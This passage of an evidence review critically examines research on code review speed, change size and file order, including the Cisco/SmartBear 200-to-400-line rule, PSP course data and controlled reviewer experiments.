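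The records are fairly good by the standards of the field. Earlier researchers who checked PSP data by hand found errors in about 5 per cent of it. Many of these errors were in students' calculations, which Paulk did not use. But nobody can check whether students logged every defect, and a student who keeps careful logs will probably record both more minutes and more defects.

### Two industrial data sets

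Paulk also obtained data from a project that used the Team Software Process, which extends the PSP to teams. Five programmers built 15 modules. They reviewed their own designs and code, and the team then inspected both, which gave Paulk four sets of results. In three of them, effectiveness was significantly higher when reviewers spent more time per line. In the fourth, the team's code inspections, effectiveness also rose with time per line, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

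This project provides weak support at best. Each analysis uses 11 to 14 modules, and the requirements kept changing. In the personal code reviews, an extra hour per KLOC was associated with a gain of about 1 point, smaller than the gain on the course. In the team's code inspections, the module's author accounted for 94 per cent of the variance, so differences between authors could easily hide an effect of speed or be mistaken for one. The project also does not test the 200-line limit, because none of the team's inspections kept to it and almost all the personal reviews did.

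The other data set has 162 code inspections from an organisation that maintains a high-reliability system. Assessors had placed the organisation at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how systematically an organisation runs its software work. Its teams followed Fagan's procedure, with a recommended limit of 250 lines per hour for the meeting. The 31 inspections that exceeded this limit found 72 per cent of the defects on average, and the slower ones found 61 per cent.

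The difference was not statistically significant, but it still weakens the case for slow reading. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 points in favour of the fast inspections to 2 points in favour of the slow ones, so a 10-point advantage for slow reading, like the one on the course, lies well outside it. A regression on program size, preparation time, meeting speed and number of inspectors explained almost none of the variance.

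Paulk suggests that the organisation had so many ways of controlling quality that others made up for a weakness in any one. This could explain why users reported almost no problems after release, but it explains the inspection results less well. If a hurried team misses a defect and testing then catches it, the customer is protected, but the defect still counts against the inspection. Good testing should therefore make poor inspections easier to see in the records.

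Paulk's explanation works only if the other controls acted before or during the inspection. Thorough preparation could be one such control, since a team that has already found most defects can meet quickly without missing many, but preparation time did not predict effectiveness either. The organisation might also have repeated inspections that went too fast and credited the extra defects to the original inspections, although Paulk does not report this.

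A simpler explanation is that teams sped up when the code was easy. A team that knows a module well may read it quickly and still find most of its defects. Paulk's regression had no measure of difficulty or familiarity, so it could not correct for either.

The figures for the slow inspections also vary widely. Paulk's standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 44 points for the slow inspections and 29 for the fast ones. With an average of 61 per cent, a standard deviation of 44 is possible only if many inspections found either nearly all the defects or nearly none. This would happen if many of the inspected modules had only one or two known defects. An inspection of a module with one defect then counts as much in the average as an inspection of a module with twenty. Pooling the defects across inspections would give a steadier comparison.

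These inspections are better evidence than the course in one respect. Fagan's procedure leaves corrections until after the meeting, so finding more defects should lengthen the recorded time less. If correction time produced much of the benefit on the course, the benefit should be smaller here, and it was. But the two settings differ in too many other ways for this to be conclusive.

Paulk concludes from his data as a whole that reviews generally became more effective as reviewers slowed down, but that no optimal speed was apparent. He suggests that each programmer use personal records to find a suitable speed, or that organisations weigh the time spent on reviews against the cost of fixing defects later.

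### Later data from the course and from industry

In later studies of the course, personal reviews also found a large share of defects, but most of these studies investigated questions other than speed. Vallespir and Nichols studied 92 programmers who took a newer version of the course between 2005 and 2010. The programmers' design reviews found 53 per cent of the defects introduced during design, and their code reviews found 62 per cent of those introduced during coding. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulk's, which cover all defects present at the time of the review. In the Danish records, code reviews account for 21 per cent of all removed defects. The records combine the defects removed during coding with those removed during compiling, so the code reviews' effectiveness could have been anywhere from about 23 to 60 per cent.

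Some of the improvement on the course might come from practice, since students learn to review only after they have written several programs. Grazioli and Nichols (2012), in *A Cross Course Analysis of Product Quality Improvement with PSP*, compared a version of the course that introduces reviews at the third program with one that introduces them at the fifth. Within each version, they found significant differences in defects during testing only between programs written with different sets of PSP methods. This is some evidence that the methods help, but reviews are only one of the methods the course introduces, and the study did not compare fast and slow reviewers.

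Nichols and Konrad applied software that searches for causal relationships to 4,940 C programs by 494 students, but left review speed for future work. Raza's *Automated Software Process Performance Analysis and Improvement Recommendation* (2017) describes a tool, calibrated on PSP data from more than 30,000 projects, that diagnoses weaknesses in a programmer's work. The tool treats review speed as a cause of the share of defects found. Raza took this assumption from earlier work, including Kemerer and Paulk's study.

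Nichols's 2020 study gives both review speeds and effectiveness for industrial teams trained in the same methods. The first organisation below had five avionics projects, and the second had 16 business-software projects.

| Organisation and type of code review | LOC per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics, author alone | 709 | 14% |
| Avionics, inspection by colleagues | 214 | 68% |
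| Business software, author alone | 332 | 25% |
| Business software, inspection by colleagues | 64 | 65% |

Within each organisation, the slower step found a far larger share of the defects present. But the slower step also brought in new readers, and the hours appear to be the total for everyone involved, so each inspector may have read faster than the table suggests. The avionics developers also ran a static analysis tool, which scans code for likely defects, around the time of their personal reviews. In Nichols's model, those reviews have zero effectiveness without the tool, so the developers seem to have found almost nothing by reading at 709 lines per hour.

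The differences in defects found are smaller when the same kind of review is compared across the two organisations. Among authors working alone, the slower group found 25 per cent of the defects and the faster group 14 per cent. Among inspection teams, the business-software teams spent more than three times as long per line as the avionics teams and found about the same share. The products and the people differed, so the extra time was not necessarily wasted, but this is another case in which much slower reviews did not find a higher share of defects.

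## The Cisco study and the 200-to-400-line rule

Most current advice on the size of a code review goes back to a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad and Budapest did 2,500 reviews of changes to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software. SmartBear, which sold the review tool they used, analysed the data and published the results in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Jason Cohen, the book's lead author, founded SmartBear.

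The reviews worked much like today's pull request reviews. According to SmartBear's summary in AgileConnection, developers could not check in a change until reviewers had approved it. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side in a browser and commented on individual lines. If they reported a defect, the author fixed it and uploaded the files again, and the review ended only when every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. The tool logged the lines of code, person-hours and defects.

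SmartBear did not fully trust the logged defects, so the analysts picked 300 of the reviews at random and read the discussions, according to the book's chapter on the study, which the blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes at length. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so rewording a comment counted as much as fixing a crash. They found no defects in 61 per cent of the sample. Densities in the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 130 defects per KLOC, and the average for all reviews was 32.

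That average seems to give every review the same weight, whatever its length. If 39 per cent of reviews have a mean density of 70 and the others have zero, the mean is about 27, which is close to 32. With equal weighting, a ten-line edit with one defect would raise the average as much as a 1,000-line change with 100 defects.

### How many lines the reviewers read

Accounts of the study usually mention 3.2 million lines of code. The AgileConnection summary, a SmartBear customer page and Cohen's interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's all give this as the amount of code reviewed, not the size of the product.

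The figure is hard to take literally. It implies an average of 1,280 lines per review, over three times the maximum SmartBear later recommended. At 400 lines an hour, the average review would have lasted more than three hours. Each developer would also have produced 6,400 lines a month.

The most likely explanation is that the tool counted whole files, including unchanged lines. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that it is important to include "all lines in a file", but he was talking about counting comments and blank lines. A few enormous uploads could also have raised the average. Or the number may be the size of the code base, described imprecisely.

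The rule's meaning depends on how SmartBear counted lines. MacIver, in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, could not tell from the book whether "200 lines" refers to lines added or to all edits. If the count includes unchanged lines, a team that applies the limit to only edited lines is allowing larger changes than the study supports.

### The three limits

The chapter gives each limit as a recommended value and a maximum:

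| | Recommended | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Code under review at one time | under 200 LOC | 400 LOC |
| Review rate | under 300 LOC per hour | 500 LOC per hour |
| Length of a review | under 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

The familiar rules are to review 200 to 400 lines at a time, at fewer than 300 to 500 lines per hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The chapter's "single best piece of advice" is to review 100 to 300 lines in 30 to 60 minutes and spend at least five minutes even on a single line.

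The one-hour limit on reviews does not follow from the limits on size and speed, although SmartBear derives it from them in the AgileConnection summary. Those limits are 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. A reviewer who spends two hours on 400 lines reads 200 lines an hour and breaks neither. The speed limit sets a minimum time, so 400 lines should take at least an hour.

SmartBear says other research agrees with the one-hour limit, and treats this as a sign that the whole study is credible. The other research is the better basis for the limit. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) traces the limit to work by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood in 2000 and 2002 and to a 1991 case study by Blakely and Boles. In *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), a graph of Dunsmore's results shows readers finding about one defect every ten minutes until around 60 minutes, when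 the rate suddenly drops. The readers may have been tired or may have already found the easier defects.

The Cisco data add little to this. The chapter says that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes, but it also describes the rate as constant across all the reviews. Both can be true only if very few reviews lasted that long.

MacIver suggests that the size limit may come from the time limit, if most people can't review much more than 200 lines in an hour. Size is speed multiplied by time, so any two of the limits largely determine the third, and their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

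### Lines of code in the denominator

The study's main chart plots defects found per KLOC against the number of lines under review. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average defect density. No review of more than 250 lines produced more than 37 defects per KLOC, according to the chapter as quoted in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*.

Suppose that every review finds exactly one defect:

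| Lines under review | Defects found | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The density falls by 95 per cent from the top row to the bottom, although every reviewer reported the same number of defects. On a chart, the points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, like Cisco's.

The count doesn't have to be fixed for this to happen. If the number of defects found grows in proportion to size raised to a power *b*, then

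defect density found ∝ size^(*b* − 1)

and the density falls whenever *b* is less than 1. With *b* at 0.5, a change four times as long yields twice as many defects at half the density.

Very short reviews make the left side of the chart even steeper, because defects come in whole numbers. A 20-line review can only have a density of 0, 50, 100 or some other multiple of 50 defects per KLOC. Any review of 31 lines or fewer that finds a defect is therefore above Cisco's average of 32.

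Researchers disagree about how misleading such curves are. Rosenberg warned about the artefact in 1997, but Malaiya replies in *Module Size & Defect Density* (2020) that long modules really do have a lower defect density if they have no more defects than short ones.

Malaiya's reply applies to reviews too. Cisco's reviewers seem to have reported fewer defects per line in larger reviews, probably not by chance. If they had found an average of 32 defects per KLOC at every size, more than a quarter of the reviews just over 250 lines would have exceeded 37 by chance, and none did. But the chart doesn't show why the density fell.

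A threshold on such a chart may have nothing to do with reviewers. Sheffield Hallam University's *Component size*, a teaching page, describes measurements by Les Hatton in which software components of about 200 to 400 lines had the fewest faults per line. *Optimal function length* (2023) argues that the U-shaped curves people cite as evidence for an ideal function length come from a mathematical artefact. The match between Hatton's range and SmartBear's is probably a coincidence.

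### Three explanations for the falling curve

Suppose a reviewer reports eight defects in a 1,000-line change, a quarter of Cisco's average density. There are at least three possible reasons.

The reviewer may have paid less attention to each line. The change might contain 40 defects, of which the reviewer missed 32. SmartBear favours this explanation, and according to the chapter, larger reviews overwhelm people. But according to the AgileConnection summary, the reason is that a reviewer who does not want to spend weeks on a review will do a worse job on each file. If haste is the cause, a patient reviewer could review a large change well.

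The change may have fewer defects per line. Perhaps it contains only ten defects, because most of it is moved or generated code, and the reviewer found 80 per cent of them. Cohen described a related effect to Dr. Dobb's. When developers change code they know is risky, reviewers take extra care and call out "every little thing", which raises the defect count. If developers make risky changes in small steps, short reviews will have high defect densities for reasons unrelated to their length.

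The reviewer may instead have stopped commenting. Someone who sees that a change needs rework may write eight comments and send it back, or may mention a mistake once when it occurs in thirty places. Cisco's procedure gave reviewers another chance to comment when the author uploaded the corrected files, but reviewers may have checked only the corrections.

Splitting the change might help if the reviewer was overwhelmed, but it would find few extra defects if the code has few. If the reviewer stopped early, they need to read the whole change again after the rework. SmartBear would have needed to know which defects the reviewers missed to choose between these explanations. Its summary illustrates "review effectiveness" with a fair comparison, in which two people read the same code and one finds more defects, but the chart compares reviews of different code.

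### Defects found per hour

The chapter also reports the detection rate, which avoids the denominator problem for size because it does not involve lines of code. It describes the rate as constant, with about 15 defects expected per hour and more only in reviews of fewer than 175 lines.

If the rate really is constant, the study's speed limit is largely a matter of arithmetic. Since density found equals detection rate divided by review rate, 15 defects an hour gives:

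- 50 defects per KLOC at 300 lines per hour
- 30 at 500 lines per hour
- 15 at 1,000 lines per hour

This curve crosses the average density of 32 at 469 lines per hour. In the Cisco data, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour had above-average densities, and 87 per cent of reviews faster than 450 had below-average densities. The apparent threshold is therefore close to the speed expected from division alone, and does not mark where reviewers begin to fail.

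The 87 per cent should also be compared with the share of all reviews that had below-average defect density. If SmartBear included reviews that found nothing, that share must have been about two-thirds, because those reviews made up 61 per cent of the total and some of the others had low densities.

Even if reviewers find the same number of defects per hour at any speed, those who read faster could miss a larger share. In code with 50 defects per thousand lines, a reviewer who finds 15 an hour catches 60 per cent of the defects at 500 lines per hour and 30 per cent at 1,000. But reviewers at Cisco chose their own speed, and may have hurried only through code with few defects.

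The constant rate is also evidence against the idea that large changes overwhelm reviewers, because an overwhelmed reviewer should find fewer defects per hour. If the number of defects found depends only on the hours spent, splitting a 1,000-line change into five reviews will find more defects only if the five reviews take longer in total.

The rate probably was not constant, though. The chapter reports that 94 per cent of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever their size, but this is only an upper limit, and the rate was zero in the 61 per cent of reviews that found no defects. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* describes the same results differently, reporting that the hourly rate started to fall above 300 lines and tailed off significantly above 500. Such a fall would be better evidence for a size limit than the density chart, but short reviews can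 produce extreme rates by chance, since one defect in two minutes is 30 an hour.

The study's findings are also hard to reconcile. If reviewers find defects at a constant hourly rate, the number of defects found per line can fall with size only if they read larger changes faster. But SmartBear found no clear correlation between size and speed, and different reviewers took widely different times over the same code. A correlation should have been easy to see, because a chart of speed against size has lines of code on both axes, which tends to make it slope upward. Shape of Code found this effect with programmers' output per hour. SmartBear's findings may all be roughly true if the data are scattered enough, but such scattered data would not support a limit at exactly 200 or 400 lines.

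### The claim that reviews find 70 to 90 per cent of defects

SmartBear's marketing now makes a stronger claim than the book. Its *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes "should yield 70-90% defect discovery".

The page gives no source for this figure, and it cannot have come from the Cisco study. SmartBear counted the defects that reviewers found but did not follow the code to see what they had missed, so it could not calculate what share of the defects they found. In the 61 per cent of reviews with no reported defects, the reviewers may have missed no defects or many.

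Industrial records show some reviews finding that many defects. But the pace SmartBear describes works out to between 133 and 400 lines an hour, and in Paulk's course data, the students who kept to 200 lines an hour found only a little over half of the defects.

The study also cannot support the claim that lightweight review matches formal inspection, which takes over five times as long according to the same page. By the chapter's own account, nobody formally inspected the same code for comparison. The chapter instead compares Cisco's results with published studies of other software, where defects may have been more or less common.

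Koopman (2012), an embedded-software specialist at Carnegie Mellon, recommends most of SmartBear's list but leaves out its endorsement of lightweight reviews. Koopman considers 300 to 500 lines an hour about twice as fast as it should be, and recommends 100 to 200 lines an hour for 60 to 120 minutes. That allows 100 to 400 lines in a session, so the maximum size is much the same as SmartBear's, at half the speed.

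Later accounts often present SmartBear's limits as more certain than the data allow. The online textbook *Modern Code Review* lists a "400-Line Rule" among "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension". It cites a 2025 analysis by Mariotto and colleagues of 212,687 pull requests, in which those of 200 to 400 lines accounted for 66 to 75 per cent of the defects detected. That share depends heavily on how many pull requests were that size, and it does not measure what proportion of their defects reviewers found. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* uses the Cisco rule to argue that a team with larger, AI-written changes now catches fewer bugs, but its data cover only change size.

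Other limits in use are quite different. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that there is very little numerical guidance and quotes a 100-line limit for changes to stable releases of the Linux kernel. Under Google's guidance, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) argues against any universal ideal, partly because splitting a change too finely can deprive reviewers of the context they need.

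### Author annotations

In about 15 per cent of the Cisco reviews, the author had written notes explaining the changes to reviewers before they started. These notes were separate from the comments in the code. Reviewers never found more than 30 defects per KLOC in these reviews, and most often they found none. In the other reviews, the defect density varied widely.

SmartBear considered two opposite interpretations. Authors who explain their code may notice and fix their own mistakes before review, which would leave fewer defects to find. Or the notes may lead reviewers to check that the code does what the author describes without asking whether it should. Annotation would be an easy way to improve code under the first interpretation but harmful under the second.

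To decide, SmartBear read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. It found many cases in which reviewers argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code, and concluded that annotation helps. These cases show that some reviewers still used their own judgement, but not how many defects reviewers missed or whether authors fixed any while writing the notes. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* takes the pessimistic view, and its author would have liked to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines.

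The difference may be smaller than it looks. Reviews most often found no defects, with or without notes. If the densities come from the 300 reviews in which SmartBear counted defects, only about 45 of those would have had notes. Authors may also be more likely to explain long changes, and no review over 250 lines had a density above 37 anyway. Careful authors may both write notes and make fewer mistakes.

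A trial could settle the question by asking randomly chosen authors to annotate their changes and counting the defects found before, during and after review. It would also have to define an annotation. Ganssle (2006), in *Code Inspection Book*, could not tell from SmartBear's book how annotating differs from writing decent comments, but thought that explaining code to someone else makes an author think harder about it. If the benefit comes from that extra thought, authors who have a tool write their annotations may lose it.

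## Controlled experiments on reviewers

An experiment can avoid two weaknesses of company records. The researchers know which defects the code contains, usually because they planted some of them, and they can randomly assign code to reviewers.

Experimenters have varied the size of a change, the order of its files, the way an author divides it and the number of people who inspect it. None of these experiments assigned reviewers a reading speed or put them under time pressure. The reviewers decided how long to take, so the experiments do not directly test whether reviewers find fewer defects when they read faster.

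### A small change and two large ones

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) compared changes of different sizes. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. They used a browser tool similar to GitHub's and looked only for mistakes in how the program would behave. Everyone reviewed the small change first and then the two large ones in random order.

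| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown, including some unchanged ones | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Known defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time, minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Implied review rate, LOC per hour | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

The choice of defects could explain some of the gap between 59 and 35 per cent, so Baum and colleagues also compared a mistake that occurred in both sizes of change, a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers found it. Change A contained two such mistakes, and only 32 to 40 per cent of reviewers found each one. Among the 25 people who reviewed change A straight after the small change, ten found the mistake in the small change but missed the first of the two in change A, and none did the reverse.

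This is good evidence that people review large changes less well, but it does not show that size is the reason, because the reviewers also spent less time on each line of the large changes. They spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, seven on change B and three on change A. At 16 seconds per line, change A would have taken more than two hours instead of 24 minutes. Baum and colleagues name faster reading, lower motivation and mental overload as possible explanations.

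Tiredness probably explains little of the gap in how often reviewers found the swapped arguments, even though the small change always came first. Reviewers found them about as often when change A came last as when it came second.

Reviewers read change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share of defects in both. Change A was mostly moved code, while change B had more complicated logic, so the reviewers may have adjusted their speed to the difficulty. A speed limit in lines per hour would not have accounted for that difference.

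The design also allows a rough comparison of speeds. Each large change came second for half the reviewers and last for the other half, so differences between the two changes cancel out. On average, reviewers spent 30 minutes on the first large change they saw and found 39 per cent of its defects. They spent 21 minutes on the other and found 31 per cent, which was 0.7 fewer defects per review but more per hour. This is weak evidence about speed, because individual results varied by far more than 0.7 defects, and by the last review the reviewers were also more practised and perhaps bored.

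Review time was also the best predictor of how many defects a person found across all three changes. In a regression by Baum and colleagues, each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found out of 22. That equals 14 percentage points for each extra hour per KLOC, compared with 2 to 4 points in Paulk's data from the Personal Software Process course. The figure may be higher because the jEdit reviewers spent only about 1.3 hours per KLOC, so an extra hour would have nearly doubled their reading time. But people who found more defects also had more comments to write, which would make their reviews longer.

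### Memory and the way people read code

Large changes might overwhelm working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. For example, a reviewer can find swapped arguments only by comparing a method call with the method's definition. The two were in neighbouring blocks of code in the small change, but in a large change the reviewer may have to remember one while searching for the other.

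Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that could be detected only by considering several parts of the code together, with a rank correlation of 0.24. For other defects, the correlation was practically zero. If overload caused the poor results on large changes, the results of people with low scores should have worsened most as the changes grew. The study found no significant difference of this kind, although a sample of 45 could easily be too small to detect one.

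The experiment also varied the order of the code within the large changes, on the theory that reviewers need to remember less when related parts are close together. Eighteen people reviewed one change in a good order and the other in a bad order, with each file kept in one piece. They found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the bad order also mixed up parts of different files, the results were inconsistent. Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants for this question, but many people dropped out.

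Eye-tracking studies suggest that reviewers do not read at a steady speed. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) summarises an experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which reviewers often scanned all the code before examining individual lines. Those who scanned too briefly took longer to find the defects. In a replication by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, people who scanned for longer found the defect sooner. Better reviewers may scan more thoroughly, so neither result shows that telling people to scan would help. But a single figure in lines per hour combines a quick first pass with much slower reading, so two reviewers with the same average may divide their time very differently.

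### Files at the top and bottom of the list

GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports in slides that more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and that almost 40 per cent of moves went to the next file in the list. If reviewers' attention fades as they work down the list, they review the files near the bottom less well.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments. In pull requests of three to ten files, the last file had about 29 per cent lower odds of receiving any comment than the first, after adjustment for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

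Comments are a poor measure of attention, because later files may have had fewer problems to comment on. A reviewer might also comment on a mistake once and expect the author to fix it in later files too, but Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in only eight.

Their experiment does rule this out, because each defect appeared at the top of the list for some participants and at the bottom for others. The 106 participants reviewed a change of five files, each with 44 to 63 lines. The first and last files each contained one planted defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants by renaming them. One defect was an incorrect condition that denied some customers a discount promised in the documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into the next case and charge the wrong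 shipping cost.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The probability of detecting the incorrect condition was about 41 per cent lower in the last file, falling from 61 to 36 per cent. *Breaking the Alphabet*, a 2026 paper on file order, says developers were 64 per cent less likely to find the defect, but that figure is the drop in the odds.

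The difference for the missing "break" was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise this mistake at a glance but must compare the code with its documentation to find the incorrect condition. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show that position matters for one defect and not the other. The data for the missing "break" are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the last file to an advantage for the first file as large as the one for the incorrect condition.

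Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so less reading time may explain some of the effect of position. When asked about the incorrect condition, 73 per cent said that its position had not influenced whether they found it.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about file order. Of these, 64 per cent were concerned or unsure about whether alphabetical order makes them miss bugs, and only 10 per cent considered it the best order. The survey measures opinions, and the answers in Fregnan's experiment suggest that reviewers judge this effect poorly.

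The same researchers then looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests. *Does Order Matter?* counts a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. The share of such files rises from 56.7 per cent at the first position to 61.5 per cent at the thirtieth, a very weak effect. Position may not be the cause, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file.

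The measure is also doubtful. It implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of the files, but a later fix may concern something outside the reviewed change. The rate was only 35 per cent for pull requests with ten files, compared with about 60 per cent for those with two or three files and those with more than 20. *Does Order Matter?* suggests that medium-sized changes give reviewers enough context without overloading them, but such a sharp drop might instead come from a few projects that make many routine ten-file changes.

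*Does Order Matter?* also reports that with each additional file in a pull request, any given file's odds of receiving a comment fall by about 8.7 per cent. Compounded over 15 more files, that is a drop of about three-quarters. Reviewers may be spreading their attention more thinly, but large pull requests may also contain more routine edits that need no comment.

### How fading attention could produce a size effect

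If reviewers pay less attention to each successive file, they will find a smaller share of the defects in longer changes, even if they read the first file equally well every time. The results for the incorrect condition give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Detection fell from 61 per cent in the first file to 36 per cent in the fifth. If it falls by the same proportion from each file to the next, the chance of finding a defect in file *k* is

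0.61 × 0.88^(*k* − 1)

The average over all files then depends on how many there are. Attention might instead depend on a file's relative position in the list, so that the last file always gets 36 per cent, whether the list has five files or twenty. The table shows the average share of defects found in each case, assuming every file has the same number of defects.

| Files in the change | Attention falls by 12% with each file | Last file always gets 36% |
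|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 36% | 47% |
| 20 | 23% | 47% |

In the middle column, a twenty-file change gets a much worse review than a five-file change. In the right-hand column, size makes almost no difference beyond five files. Fregnan's experiment cannot show which column is right, because every participant reviewed five files. Researchers could find out by placing the same defect in the fifth file of both a five-file change and a twenty-file change.

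Even if the middle column is right, splitting a change helps only if attention recovers between the parts. A reviewer who goes through four five-file changes without a break may be as inattentive by the end as one who reviews all twenty files together.

### The same code as one change or two

Di Biase and colleagues directly tested the effect of splitting up a change. They asked 28 professional developers, doctoral students and master's students to review changes to a small Java game. The changes added new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and reorganised some existing code. They covered about 100 lines in seven files and included three planted defects. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the others received the new behaviour and the reorganisation separately.

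| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time, minutes | 14.2 | 13.4 |

Splitting the code did not help reviewers find more defects. Both groups read the same code at about the same speed, so the study comes close to isolating the effect of change size. But the study is small, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that splitting could have lowered the share of defects found by as much as 26 percentage points or raised it by as much as 12. Only one participant found the third defect, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the other two.

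The reduction in false alarms was statistically significant, but it amounts to only five comments. Di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, and a standard correction for the three kinds of comment would make the result non-significant. The difference in suggested improvements was not significant. False alarms waste an author's time, so fewer of them would be a benefit of splitting, even if reviewers still missed as many defects.

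A 100-line change is also already small by any common standard, so the experiment shows little about whether to split a 1,000-line change, where reviewers have more time to tire and lose focus.

These results weaken the case for smaller changes based on the jEdit figures. The jEdit reviewers did much better on a small change, but they also spent far more time per line on it. If they did better because of the extra time, splitting a 490-line change into 16 parts will help only if the reviewer spends more than 24 minutes on all the parts combined. Small changes might encourage reviewers to spend that time, because five or ten minutes is easier to find than two hours.

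Splitting a change can also hide defects. If a developer puts a method in one pull request and the calls to it in another, a reviewer will find swapped arguments only by remembering the method or looking it up. Di Biase and colleagues divided their code by purpose, which probably keeps related lines together. Dividing a change only to stay below a line limit could separate them, and Baum and colleagues leave open what happens when small changes require an "unnatural" division of the work.

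### How far the artificial tasks carry over

Reviewers in these experiments mostly read unfamiliar code and could not ask its author questions. At work, they usually know the program better, which should make fast reading safer. They also see far fewer defects at work. The small jEdit change had three defects in 31 lines, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad. Finding defects regularly may keep reviewers alert, so their attention could fade faster in ordinary work.

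Of the 92 participants who submitted a review of the small jEdit change, 37 quit during one of the large ones. On average, they had done worse on the small change than those who continued. A developer who loses patience at work may instead approve the rest of the change without reading it properly. The 35 per cent of defects found in the large changes comes only from participants who continued, so it may be too high for reviewers in general.

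The sessions were also too short to provide much evidence about the recommended limit of 60 to 90 minutes. The jEdit participants spent about an hour reviewing in total, and those in di Biase's study spent less than 15 minutes.

### A randomised experiment on real inspections

The experiment at Lucent by Porter and colleagues avoided most of these problems because the inspectors were professionals working on a compiler their company needed. It compared inspection arrangements by the density of defects found, which is less of a problem here than in company records because random assignment should give each arrangement a similar mixture of good and bad code.

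For each of the 88 inspections, Porter and colleagues randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and whether one team or two would inspect the code. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the first team's defects before the second team began. The researchers also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers.

Teams of two found as many defects as teams of four, while single reviewers found fewer. Two separate teams of two did no better than one team of four. Requiring repairs between two inspections had no clear benefit, and with teams of two it doubled the typical time between the inspection request and the end of the meetings, from 10 to 20 working days.

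The four-person inspections used significantly more staff time per line than the two-person ones but did not find more defects. The extra time came from having more reviewers, who did not necessarily read more slowly. Studies that measure effort in staff-hours per KLOC don't distinguish between adding reviewers and reading more slowly, so a manager who reads that spending more hours reveals more defects could wrongly conclude that adding reviewers will help. The evidence against larger teams is limited, though, because only 13 inspections used a single team of four reviewers.

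It is not clear why the larger teams did no better. Individual reviewers found about as many defects in teams of either size, and teammates seldom found the same ones. Porter and colleagues noticed that teams of four rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and they suspect that some of the rejected reports described real defects.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the pieces of code averaged 300 lines and inspectors generally kept to a company limit of 300 lines in at most two hours.

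In a follow-up analysis, Porter and colleagues looked for the causes of the large differences between inspections. In their model, three factors account for about half the variation in defects found: which part of the compiler the code belonged to, how long the code was, and whether either of two particular reviewers took part. These factors mattered far more than the number of reviewers or teams. Most parts of the compiler had only one author, so the differences between parts may be due to their authors. They conclude that better ways of finding defects would improve inspections more than reorganising the teams.

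Reviewers who prepared for longer found slightly more defects, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation between meeting length and defects found was 0.57. Porter and colleagues left both times out of their model because finding a defect takes up time and can start a discussion. They point out that the advice to require a minimum review time relies on the same kind of correlation, so it has the same problem. Randomly assigned time limits would have shown how much the extra time helped, but the experiment set no limit on preparation.

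## Large changes, fast reviews and later defects in project histories

Review tools such as Gerrit record who reviewed each change and when they approved it, and software projects keep a history of every later bug fix. Researchers can join the two to study thousands of real reviews without recruiting anyone or planting defects. However, they can't control who reviewed what, and the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

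### From a review to a later bug fix

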